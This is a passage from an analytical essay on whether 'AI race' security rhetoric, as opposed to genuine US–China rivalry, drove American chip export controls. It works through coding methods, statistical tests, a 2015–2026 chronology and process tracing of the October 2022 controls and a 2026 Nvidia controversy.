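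κ = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53.

Here, each coder would confirm only 25 of the 40 statements that the other called securitizing. Mistakes that large would hide much of any effect the rhetoric had.

### What studies of the texts have found

In *Contending Frames* (2021), Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared four ways of presenting AI in public discussion: as a competition among great powers, as killer robots, as an economic gold rush and as the end of work. The comparison is useful because people now write so much more about AI that a raw count of almost any theme will rise, so a researcher needs to know whether talk of competition has grown as a *share* of writing about AI. But a competition frame is too broad to measure securitization, since Bessent's statement and Aschenbrenner's would both fall within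 it.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analyzed the language in more detail, using thirty codes such as "adversary", "militarization" and "regulation". They drew the initial codes from securitization theory and added more after a first reading of their twenty-five texts. They then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. They found 696 references to China in the report of the National Security Commission on AI, which had warned about China's progress. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of the codings in that report and 1.60% in President Biden's 2023 executive order, while "regulation" made up 3.34% and 20.32%, respectively.

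These differences are large, but they may partly reflect each body's purpose. A national security commission will write about military matters in any year. The highest share for "militarization", 43.7%, came from the Congressional Research Service report *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. The service informs Congress and does not campaign for policies, so the high share probably reflects the report's subject more than any wish to alarm. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also noticed that most of the threat-based texts dated from Trump's first term and that risk-based ones were more common under Biden. They call this inconclusive, and two of Trump's executive orders differed in tone. To detect a change over time, a researcher would need the same kind of document from the same office year after year.

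*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines how senators responded to industry witnesses at the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024. It finds that the witnesses linked lightly regulated AI to American values, and that several senators then took up the link. That is closer to evidence of acceptance than a count of speeches, although the senators may already have believed it. Searching the hearings for "China" would be a poor way to measure talk of a race. Rijul Gupta, the chief executive of DeepMedia AI, mentioned China to warn senators against copying its state-driven approach to regulation, but a keyword search would count that passage as talk of a race.

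Chinese officials use security language too. Jinghan Zeng argues in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) that the central government presents AI as a security matter in order to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. He describes a largely domestic audience, so the language can work even if Americans never hear or accept it. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reports that the State Council's 2017 AI plan, for example, called on China to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in international competition over AI and to protect national security. Under the coding rule, this is at least a description of competition with security language attached. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the claim that people promote the stronger forms of the race narrative almost exclusively in the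 West. That may be right about a race to decisive dominance, but it would be wrong about security language in general, and a study that coded only English texts could not show that difference.

### Who promoted the race narrative, and for what

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors, gives the most detailed account of the narrative's promoters, covering 2017 to 2025. The Transformer article, which draws mainly on that paper, begins with the State Council's plan. American technology and defence circles noticed the plan at once. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, soon published a sponsored article in The Atlantic that compared the contest to the space race. The table lists some later cases.

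| Year | Who | What they said about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | It had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | Restrictions would make the US fall behind Chinese competitors | Room to innovate in areas such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt | Its plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans | More research money, more Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
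| 2024 | A campaign funded by Andreessen Horowitz | A California safety bill would let it take the lead | Defeat of the bill, SB 1047 |
| 2024 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Allied democracies should outpace authoritarian rivals | Limits on rivals' access to advanced chips |
| 2025 | American Edge Project, funded by Meta | State laws would help it surge ahead | No patchwork of state AI rules |
| 2025 | OpenAI | American AI must prevail over Chinese authoritarian AI | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |

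OpenAI's 2025 entry comes from its comments on the AI Action Plan, which mention China more than 30 times and invoke it in every policy proposal. Among the military contractors, Alex Karp of Palantir and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI both warned about China while seeking a larger AI budget for the Pentagon, and both companies won large defence contracts in those years. Aschenbrenner's interest was as an investor. Shortly after publishing his essay, he started a fund that invests mostly in energy, chips and data centres and is now said to manage more than $1.5 billion.

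This is good evidence that people with very different aims all found China a useful argument. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." In Altman's case, an official later concluded that the Chinese project was just a sales pitch. The evidence that the argument worked is weaker. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, as the campaign against the bill wanted, but in his veto message he objected mainly that it singled out models by cost and size and neglected how risky their uses were.

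The method is also limited because someone tracing the race narrative will collect the occasions on which lobbyists invoked China, but learn little about how often they made the same request without mentioning it. A sample drawn from all the comments on the Action Plan would include both kinds of request. A researcher could then check whether the government adopted more of the proposals that invoked China than of similar proposals that did not. Transformer also discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funded CSET and the research organisation RAND. The article names all three among the likely influences on Biden's chip policy, so the funding does not seem to have led Transformer to leave out its funder's role.

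### Lobbying as a source of independent variation

If companies talk about China for commercial reasons, some of the rhetoric should vary independently of the rivalry. For example, Zuckerberg testified before the Senate in 2018 because the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data, a scandal unrelated to China. California legislators also chose when to debate SB 1047 without regard to relations with Beijing. Both of these American disputes led to talk of a Chinese threat.

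Whether companies are fighting a domestic rule in a given month could serve as what economists call an *instrumental variable*. An instrument changes the supposed cause, is unrelated to the confounders, and affects the outcome only through that cause. In the simplest case, the researcher divides the instrument's effect on the outcome by its effect on the cause. Suppose strong rhetoric is 20 percentage points more common in months when companies are fighting a domestic rule, and restrictive measures against China are 6 points more common. Dividing 6 by 0.20 gives 30, so strong rhetoric would appear to raise the chance of a measure by 30 percentage points.

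But companies also lobby officials directly, give money and place their people in government. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the arms race framing as a critical asset for American AI companies because it brings them government patronage, so they are unlikely to rely on public speeches alone. If direct lobbying produced 4 of the 6 points in the example, the rhetoric produced only 2, and its true effect was 10 points. The 4 points from lobbying added 20 points to the estimate because the method divided them by 0.20 too.

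Lobbyists also speak up when rivalry rises, so the instrument would be a poor substitute for measuring the rivalry. The narrative took off after China's 2017 plan. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks immediately cited it to defend the repeal of Biden's executive order. Speeches prompted by Chinese products, like those given by generals, are not independent of the rivalry.

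The instrument would work best for outcomes that the lobbyists do not care about. A company that invokes China to defeat a Californian safety bill has little reason to lobby over whether American and Chinese diplomats meet, so if diplomatic talks suffered after such campaigns, direct lobbying would be a less likely explanation. But one campaign in Sacramento probably adds very little to the rhetoric about China in Washington, which would make the instrument weak and its estimates unreliable.

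Chip exports pose a further difficulty because supporters and opponents of export controls use the same narrative. American Compass, in *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, calls on Congress to ban sales of advanced AI chips to entities based in China, so that the United States does not trade away its leadership. David Feith, in a piece for the Hudson Institute, calls computing power China's principal chokepoint and says that export controls exist to preserve that chokepoint. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told The Wire China that strong chip controls should not be negotiable. On the other side, ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, argues that the United States will not achieve AI dominance if its companies lose access to global markets. Phenomenal World (2025) traces the Trump administration's turn towards exporting American AI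 technology partly to technology businesses that had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls.

A general index of race talk would combine speeches that call for export controls with speeches that call for more exports. Suppose strong rhetoric raised the chance of new controls by 15 percentage points when speakers demanded controls, and lowered it by 15 when they demanded exports. With equal numbers of each, the average effect would be zero, and a researcher might conclude that rhetoric has no effect. Coders should therefore record what each speaker asked for.

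### Measuring rivalry without speeches

"Rivalry" can refer to three contests between the United States and China. General strategic rivalry concerns military power, Taiwan and influence in Asia. Technological competition concerns who makes the best chips and models, and who uses AI most widely. A race to AGI would be a contest to build one particular kind of system first. States can compete over technology without racing to AGI. Ferguson (2026) adds that a handful of companies are running their own race alongside the one between the two superpowers. An indicator that measures one of these contests well may be useless for another.

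Counts of ships, missiles and aircraft measure general strategic rivalry, but much of the public data in English on Chinese forces comes from the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on Chinese military power. A researcher can use the report's count of warships, but its judgements about what China intends to do with them are threat assessments, so they are part of the rhetoric she is trying to separate from the rivalry.

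Taiwan is the most dangerous dispute between the two countries, and Taiwan's defence ministry publishes daily counts of Chinese military aircraft near the island. A researcher can use these counts to track China's conduct from week to week, but political gestures can also affect them. Beijing held large exercises after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. A speech could have a similar effect, so the researcher should use only counts from before it. The dispute also bears on AI because Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, but the number of flights shows very little about how hard either side is competing over AI.

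Chip and computing capacity is a better guide to technological competition. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire says what matters is the number and quality of AI chips each country can make. According to ITIF, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910 chip in 2019. Huawei then moved production to mainland China under American restrictions, and by 2022 it was making a slightly improved version there. State funding for Chinese chips began earlier, in 2014, according to FDD (2025), an advocacy group that favours export controls. The 2017 plan already listed a lack of high-end chips among China's weaknesses.

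This indicator also depends on American policy, because U.S. controls reduce the number of good chips China can buy. A fall in Chinese capacity might therefore mean that China is trying less hard or that the United States is trying harder to stop it. A researcher also cannot count the controls as rivalry if they are the outcome she wants to explain. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that American licensing requirements on Nvidia's H20 chip led to a multibillion-dollar inventory charge. The requirements are observable conduct, but they could still mediate the effect of rhetoric, since speeches may have helped bring them about.

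Estimates of the gap between the two countries' models often come from people with something to argue for. Tran (2025) notes that Sacks put China three to six months behind in AI. Bessent, who served in the same administration, said that China was trailing substantially. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has described China as "nanoseconds behind" and, at another time, called the United States generations ahead in chips. A researcher should code such remarks as rhetoric. To measure the gap itself, she could give both countries' models the same tests and record how many months pass before a Chinese model matches each new American score, though this would leave out models that companies haven't released. One figure also can't describe the whole contest. Huang said that China has twice as much energy as the United States, and Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns that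 attention to chips, cloud services and models overlooks China's position in the lower layers of the industry.

Private companies do most of the AI spending in the United States, so state spending, though it looks simpler to measure, would greatly understate how hard the country is competing. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* puts American private investment in AI at nearly $300 billion in 2025 and federal AI contracts at just over $7 billion in 2026. For China, an often-cited figure is the 1 trillion yuan in investment that the Bank of China announced. The bank is state-owned, so the figure may count as state support, though much of it will presumably be loans. The announcement is also partly rhetoric until the bank has provided the money.

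Researchers could also keep a log of hostile or protective acts, with a fixed rule for what to include. Zhang (2026) describes two acts from spring 2026 that would belong in it, whatever the two governments said about them. In late April, China's planning agency blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a company of Chinese origin that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. On 30 April, the American communications regulator tightened restrictions on electronics-testing laboratories in mainland China and Hong Kong. Trump and Xi met in Beijing only weeks later, and a researcher who relied on the tone of that summit might have underestimated the rivalry.

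Combining these indicators into one score would be a mistake. Military flights near Taiwan might dominate the total in a year when competition over chips had eased, and a researcher analyzing an export decision would then control for the wrong kind of rivalry.

### Chinese companies and the Chinese military

One source of rivalry is how China organises its economy. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, asks how easily a foreign government can tell civilian uses of a technology from military ones, which he calls "distinguishability". If distinguishability is low, chips bought for a shopping website and chips bought for weapons design look much the same from abroad, so a government that only wants to be safe will restrict both.

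Kot argues that the technology is only part of what makes civilian and military uses hard to tell apart. It is also harder when a state can press private companies to serve its goals, and when civilian and military industries share much of their work. On this argument, a data centre in China worries Washington more than one in Japan partly because China's government could more easily turn it to military use. This is a material explanation for a difference that Wendt would attribute to the history of relations between states.

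To test the idea, Kot traces American export policy since the 1990s. Washington used to approve sales of dual-use goods to Chinese civilian buyers and refuse those that would directly and significantly help the military. As Chinese companies, the state and the army became harder to separate, especially under Xi, officials lost confidence that they could identify the final user. Kot argues that this helps explain why they moved from restricting particular buyers to restricting advanced technologies for all of China. If so, the shift could have happened without anyone wanting a race.

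Kot's measure is useful for separating out rhetoric because a researcher can observe ownership rules, defence contracts and military ties without relying on American speeches. But American officials react to what they *believe* about those ties, and security rhetoric may shape their beliefs. A speech that presents every Chinese company as an arm of the army would make companies and the army seem impossible to distinguish, even if the companies had changed nothing. Kot acknowledges that he is clarifying a way of thinking American policymakers already use, and that relying on a single case limits how widely his theory applies. His account would be much stronger evidence against rhetoric as the explanation if policy had followed changes in Chinese law and industry while American rhetoric stayed steady.

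Kot also sensibly limits the phrase "AI arms race". In the narrow sense, it means states competing to build up weapons and forces, and he does not think the United States and China spend abnormal amounts on AI weapons. He defends the phrase only as a metaphor for competition driven by the fear of falling behind. Evidence of such competition can't establish that either government is racing to AGI.

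### Whether China is racing to general AI

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that competition with China is real but questions whether it is a decisive race to AGI that would give the winner a permanent advantage. Official Chinese plans such as the AI+ Initiative and the latest five-year plan barely mention AGI, which gives his view some support. *China's AI Strategy* (Balavadze, 2026) describes Beijing's goal as making AI as ubiquitous as electricity by 2030 and building an "intelligent society" by 2035. China's planning agency has also compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which are technologies that governments want to spread through the economy, unlike a weapon that would give its first owner lasting dominance.

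Transformer points out that the usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests broad usefulness more than a machine that surpasses people. A researcher who counts every use of the term as a reference to AGI in the American sense will overestimate the ambition of Chinese texts.

Chinese plans are official statements, so anyone who refuses to infer a race from American politicians' rhetoric should be equally careful about citing those plans as evidence that there isn't one. A government trying to build AGI in secret would have good reason to publish documents about using AI in factories and hospitals.

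China's conduct supports the same conclusion as its plans, though less firmly than critics of the race narrative suggest. These critics stress that Beijing has not centralised computing power. But the American government has not put the country's computing power into one project either, and few people conclude from this that there is no American race to AGI, because they look at the companies. By that standard, China has competitors too, since the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, though their companies have far less money than the American ones. Balavadze also reports that Beijing is taking a state-led approach to cloud services and data centres. That would help AI spread through the economy, which is Beijing's stated aim, but the government could later direct more of the centres' capacity to a few large models.

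The best contrary evidence is that Chinese companies may be doing less than they want to. According to Feith, leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly named the shortage of advanced chips as the main constraint on their ambitions. Low spending on huge training runs could then reflect American controls rather than a lack of interest. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says in the Transformer article that with fewer chips and less capital, it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale. Both Feith and Ng point to the shortage, but neither account establishes what the laboratories would do without it.

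Some Chinese scientists favour a different route to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, argue that true AGI needs a body to act in the physical world. If the government came to agree, a serious Chinese effort might show up as spending on robots, and counts of chips in data centres would partly miss it.

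Other signs of urgency are easier to explain without AGI. Williams (2025) argues that Xi has built the party's economic agenda around dominance in AI, to serve growth, military change and the security of China's digital systems. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Together with the Bank of China's announcement and the blocked sale of Manus, this is strong evidence that Beijing regards AI as strategically valuable and wants to keep its talent and companies. A government competing only over technology would do all of these things, so they are weak evidence that Beijing is also racing to AGI.

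On balance, the evidence to late 2026 suggests intense technological competition and real AGI ambitions in some Chinese companies, but not a state-led race. Rendall and colleagues reach a similar judgement. Confidence in this conclusion should be moderate, mainly because of secrecy. But earlier alarms are a reason not to abandon it too quickly, since Altman was telling American intelligence officials about a Chinese AGI project as early as 2017.

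How Chinese buyers use additional chips would be better evidence of Beijing's aims than more speeches. If Washington keeps allowing sales of chips such as the H200, the shortage should ease, and observers could see where the chips go. If Beijing were racing to AGI, it would be expected to steer a large share to a few laboratories for very large training runs, whereas under a policy of spreading AI through the economy, the chips would go to many companies and public services. The result might still be mixed because, as speakers noted in IST's *How China Builds AI Power*, state-owned enterprises, start-ups and leading AI companies have different incentives and depend on Western technology to different degrees. A laboratory could also buy up chips to pursue AGI on its own initiative, so researchers would have to find out whether the government had directed the chips there.

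## What the order of events shows, 2015 to 2026

If security rhetoric produced the AI race, the rhetoric must have come first, so the simplest check on that claim is to put the events in order. The table below separates the two states' actions and capabilities (rivalry), statements by officials and their advisers (rhetoric), and US government actions on technology trade with China (measures). It lists government documents by the date they bear or the date they were published.

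| Date | Rivalry | Rhetoric | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Feb 2015 | | | US restricts exports to four Chinese supercomputing bodies |
| May 2015 | China issues Made in China 2025 | | |
| 9–15 Mar 2016 | AlphaGo, from a Google-owned company, beats Lee Sedol at Go | | |
| 12 Oct 2016 | | White House publishes two reports on AI | |
| July 2017 | China adopts a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 | The same plan presents AI as a focus of international competition | |
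| 18 Dec 2017 | | US National Security Strategy presents China as a challenger to American power | |
| 13 Aug 2018 | | | US bars federal agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment |
| 24 June 2019 | | | US restricts exports to five more supercomputing bodies |
| 1 Mar 2021 | | National Security Commission on AI publishes its final report | |
| 9 Apr 2021 | | | US restricts exports to seven more |
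| 7 Oct 2022 | | | US restricts advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for all of China |
| Oct 2023 | | | US revises and tightens the 2022 controls |
| 19 Nov 2024 | | US-China commission proposes a "Manhattan Project-like" AGI programme | |
| 20 Jan 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | | |
| Apr 2025 | | | US requires a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China |
| July 2025 | | AI Action Plan describes a race for global dominance (23 July) | US agrees to let H20 sales resume |
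| Oct 2025 | China announces broad controls on rare earths | | |
| Dec 2025 | | | Congress drops the Gain AI Act, which would have limited chip sales |
| Nov 2026 | | Members of both parties demand new chip controls | US restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips (16 Nov) |

Made in China 2025 was an industrial plan to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers in ten sectors, and AI was not its main subject. The two White House reports of October 2016 give an idea of how American officials talked about AI before the race narrative. They dealt mostly with research funding, safety and regulation. One noted that Chinese researchers had overtaken Americans in the number of journal articles on deep learning, but it recommended more research and did not warn of a threat to the nation's survival.

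China's far more ambitious AI plan of July 2017 called for the country to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Military and civilian researchers were to share their work. The plan noted that other developed countries already treated AI as a matter of competitiveness and national security. Two academics who had advised the Chinese government told The New York Times that month that AlphaGo's victory had deeply impressed Chinese politicians.

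The Chinese plan came after an advance by an American-owned company and some fairly calm American planning documents, but before most of the American alarm. There was so little American talk of an AI race in 2016 that it can hardly have produced the plan. For 2017, the sequence supports the view that rivalry and technology came first, but it doesn't show that Washington had to respond with alarm.

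### What precedence can and cannot prove

The order of events can rule out a cause more easily than it can establish one. Speeches about an AI race did not cause the export restrictions of February 2015, because the speeches came later. The restrictions of 2022 followed years of such speeches, but that order alone does not show whether the speeches helped cause them.

A chronology's starting date can also determine what appears to come first. If it begins with China's plan and the American reaction in 2017, rhetoric seems to lead to restrictions. If it begins in February 2015, restrictions come first. If it begins in 2014 with the Pentagon's Third Offset strategy, military planning comes first.

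Companies and governments also act on what they expect, so part of a measure's effect can come before the measure itself. As Washington tightened its controls, some Chinese companies built up huge stockpiles of Nvidia chips, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Nvidia CEO meets with Chinese trade officials in Beijing* (2025). A buyer who expects a ban next month orders this month. Similarly, if Chinese officials fund domestic chip factories because they foresee American controls, the funding will look like independent evidence of rivalry.

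Private statements cause a similar problem. Sam Altman made his 2017 claim about a Chinese AGI project privately, so a researcher who collected only that year's published speeches would have missed it. Government measures can also start in private. On 26 August 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China, citing concern about military use. Nvidia disclosed this to investors on 31 August. The table dates the chip controls to 7 October, but the main restriction had applied to Nvidia for six weeks by then.

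The release of DeepSeek's R1 affected all three columns. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes R1 as roughly competitive with OpenAI's ChatGPT-4 and far more efficient, and reports that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value afterwards. The model raised American estimates of China's abilities and gave David Sacks a talking point. It also led the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party to examine how DeepSeek had obtained its chips. In April, officials told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20, a chip it had designed to stay within the earlier limits.

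DeepSeek's R1 model came before both January's speeches and April's licence requirement, and it gave officials a direct reason to look again at Nvidia's Chinese sales. The order of the speeches and the requirement therefore doesn't show that rhetoric led to the restriction. The dates can also exaggerate R1's influence. DeepSeek almost certainly did not prompt Alexandr Wang's "AI War" advertisement, which appeared one day after R1 but must have taken longer than that to prepare.

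Three months after the H20 restriction, the administration agreed to reverse it. Phenomenal World credits personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argued that America gained if China depended on American chips. The reversal came in the same month as the Action Plan, whose cover read "Winning the Race", so policy loosened while race rhetoric was prominent.

The next episode is better evidence that words can matter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC that Washington wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. According to Phenomenal World, the remark angered Chinese officials so much that they quickly told developers not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later the internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia chips. Unlike most claims about the race narrative, this account links particular words to an identifiable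 audience that responded soon afterward. But Beijing also wanted customers for Chinese chips, so the remark may only have given it an occasion to act. Lutnick was also expressing contempt for China rather than warning against it, so the episode is better evidence of the effects of insults than of securitizing rhetoric.

### Two statistical tests of timing

Statisticians have ways to go beyond lining up dates by eye. One is the interrupted time series, which compares the trend in an outcome before and after an event. For a count of American restrictions in each year, the researcher would fit

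restrictions = *a* + *b* × time + *c* × after + *d* × time since the event,

where "after" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The jump at the event is *c*, and *d* is the change in slope.

If Washington had imposed one restriction per year before China's 2017 plan and three per year afterwards, the method would easily detect the change. It could not identify the cause, because the new National Security Strategy came five months after the plan and tariffs on Chinese goods followed in 2018. Comparing the trend with restrictions on Chinese goods unrelated to AI would help. If those rose just as fast, general hostility would be a better explanation than talk about AI.

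The other method is the Granger test, which the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969. It asks whether past values of one series improve a prediction of another. In a simple monthly version,

restrictions this month = *a* + *b* × restrictions last month + *c* × speeches last month + error.

If *c* differs from zero by more than chance would explain, speeches "Granger-cause" restrictions. The term overstates the finding, since the test only measures prediction. Politicians can give a speech within days of a shock, while officials need months to write a rule. After R1, politicians gave speeches in January and officials restricted the H20 in April. If every shock worked like that, a test that looked back three months would find that speeches predict restrictions extremely well, even if the speeches had no influence on officials.

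The table's eight American restrictions in almost twelve years are also too few for a reliable statistical test. Quarterly data from 2015 to 2026 would give 48 observations, and a test that includes the previous four quarters could use 44 of them. It would have to estimate nine coefficients from eight restrictions, several of which extended earlier ones. Counting smaller actions, such as each company added to a trade blacklist, would give more data, but a shock like DeepSeek would still affect both the speeches and the blacklist at the same time.

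### Process tracing and the October 2022 controls

With so few events, a close study of one decision can be more informative than a test on all of them. Researchers who do process tracing often use a set of tests that the political scientist Stephen Van Evera named. A hoop test checks for evidence that must exist if an explanation is right. Failing the test seriously weakens the explanation, but passing only keeps it under consideration. A smoking-gun test checks for evidence that would be very surprising unless the explanation were right. Finding that evidence strongly supports the explanation, while not finding it weakens the explanation only slightly, because most true explanations don't leave such evidence.

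To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a researcher is initially 50% confident that an explanation is true. In a hoop test, she might have a 95% chance of finding the evidence if the explanation is true and a 60% chance if it is false. Finding it raises her confidence to only 61%, but not finding it lowers her confidence to 11%. In a smoking-gun test, the chances might be 20% and 2%. Finding the evidence then raises her confidence to 91%, and not finding it lowers her confidence to only 45%.

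The chip controls of October 2022 are a natural test case because both sides cite them as evidence. If military rivalry drove the controls, officials should have given military reasons for restricting Chinese computing before the race narrative took off in 2017. The rivalry explanation passes this hoop test. In the Federal Register (2015), officials wrote that China's National University of Defense Technology had used American processors to build two supercomputers "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". For that reason, they added the university and three supercomputing centres to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods.

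Later listings followed the same reasoning. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) noted that the computer maker Sugon had publicly acknowledged military customers and that a research institute of the Chinese army's General Staff owned another listed entity. When the Biden administration added seven more entities in 2021, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said supercomputing was vital to nuclear and hypersonic weapons, according to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities* (2021).

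The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) continues this series, citing all three earlier rounds and tightening the restrictions on 28 organisations already on the list. It gives China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance of its own citizens as reasons, and quotes an intelligence assessment that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. It does not describe a race that America must win. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) again gave military modernisation and surveillance as its reasons.

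In 2015 the concern was nuclear simulation, but by 2022 AI had become part of the reasoning. Officials also wrote that year that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and to run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and they mentioned its announced intention to lead the world in AI by 2030. That goal comes from China's 2017 plan, which had also set off American talk of a race. The 2022 document is a partial case under the coding rule for securitizing rhetoric, because it describes competition and a threat to national security but not a threat to America's survival. For chipmaking equipment, the Bureau also suspended an ordinary procedure, citing an "urgent need" to counter China and skipping the usual period for public comment before a rule takes effect.

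The stated reasons are weak evidence of officials' motives. Officials acting under a law about national security and foreign policy will give reasons of that kind whether they were thinking about nuclear warheads, AGI or the next election. The timing of the military argument is more informative, because officials were already making it in 2015, when there was hardly an AI race narrative for them to disguise.

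The claim that the narrative drove the controls also has to pass a hoop test, because it can be true only if the people who shaped the rule had encountered the narrative before they decided. The claim passes. According to Transformer, the small circle behind the controls included Jason Matheny, who had worked for the National Security Commission on AI and had studied existential risk at Oxford. The commission had recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment nineteen months before the rule.

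The AGI version of the narrative fits the dates less well. By Transformer's own account, key members of the administration became increasingly concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release, the month after the controls, though the small group of drafters may have thought about AGI sooner than their colleagues. Transformer also lists model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, among the things the administration restricted in October 2022. But the control on weights came with Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 (*BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, The National Law Review, 2026). A control on weights in 2022 would have suggested that officials already had a race between advanced models in mind. The later date makes it more plausible that beliefs about AGI shaped Biden's last controls than that they produced his first ones.

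The older military argument does not explain why the controls became so much broader in 2022. From 2015 to 2021, Washington added a few organisations at a time to a list. In 2022 it restricted a whole class of chips for all of China, with a presumption that it would refuse most licences, and the Bureau expected about 1,600 extra applications a year. Kot would explain this change by the growing difficulty of telling Chinese companies from the Chinese military. The text supports him, because the officials wrote that China's policy of military-civil fusion made it harder to tell which goods were meant for forbidden uses.

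In a speech on 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that America had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, and that in advanced chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". This suggests a broader aim than keeping chips out of weapons, which would not require the largest possible lead. The speech came three weeks after the letter to Nvidia, so it can't have caused that decision, but it is useful as a report of what officials were thinking. It doesn't separate the two explanations, because a realist would expect a great power to want a large lead over its rival whatever its think tanks were saying.

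Decisive evidence of the narrative's influence might be an earlier draft that restricted only military buyers, together with a memo in which officials rejected it because China must not win the race to advanced AI. Testimony that the Pentagon was content with the narrower version would also count. Decisive evidence for rivalry would be a pre-2017 plan for country-wide chip controls, or new intelligence about chips in Chinese weapons that prompted the drafting. None of this is public. For now, military rivalry is enough to explain why Washington restricted Chinese supercomputing at all. The narrative may have helped to widen the restrictions to the whole country, but nobody has shown that it did.

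### The Nvidia controversy of 2026

The events of late 2026 look at first like a natural experiment. On 29 October, The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, had passed information to Beijing after becoming close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. It also reported suspicions that Megaspeed had steered Nvidia chips to China. These are allegations, and The Straits Times' *AI, spies and Jensen Huang* reports that China's foreign ministry called the spying claims baseless and that Megaspeed said it was checking its compliance with the export rules. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned eleven days later with President Trump's support.

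Hawkish talk rose sharply. Representative Michael McCaul called Nvidia's actions "borderline treason and espionage", and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, compared the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to selling rocket engines to the Soviets during the space race, Truthout reports. Sponsors in both parties demanded that Congress add three bills to the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track where advanced chips go, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over chip exports, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. On 3 December, five weeks after the first report, the sponsors won the last approval they needed from a fellow lawmaker, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

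The timing is useful to a researcher because a newspaper chose it. China did not build more warships or release a better model that week, so the rivalry stayed roughly constant while the rhetoric increased sharply. It is tempting to compare this with the year before, 2025, when Nvidia and the White House persuaded Congress to drop the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers of AI chips priority over Chinese ones. The administration then cleared sales of the more powerful H200 to China.

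In a clean natural experiment, though, the event would affect the bills only through the rhetoric. Here, the reports also contained claims about what the bills were meant to stop. If Nvidia chips had reached China through Singapore, a legislator who ignored every speech would still have had a reason to want chips tracked. Huang then added to this information in closed testimony. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports, citing Representative Gregory Meeks, that Huang accepted that some chips had ended up in China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

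The controversy also weakened the bills' main opponent, Nvidia, which had spent heavily to defeat the Gain AI Act. By early December, the company was signalling that it might support some limits on exports to American adversaries, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A bill's progress could therefore reflect either more rhetoric from its supporters or less opposition from Nvidia.

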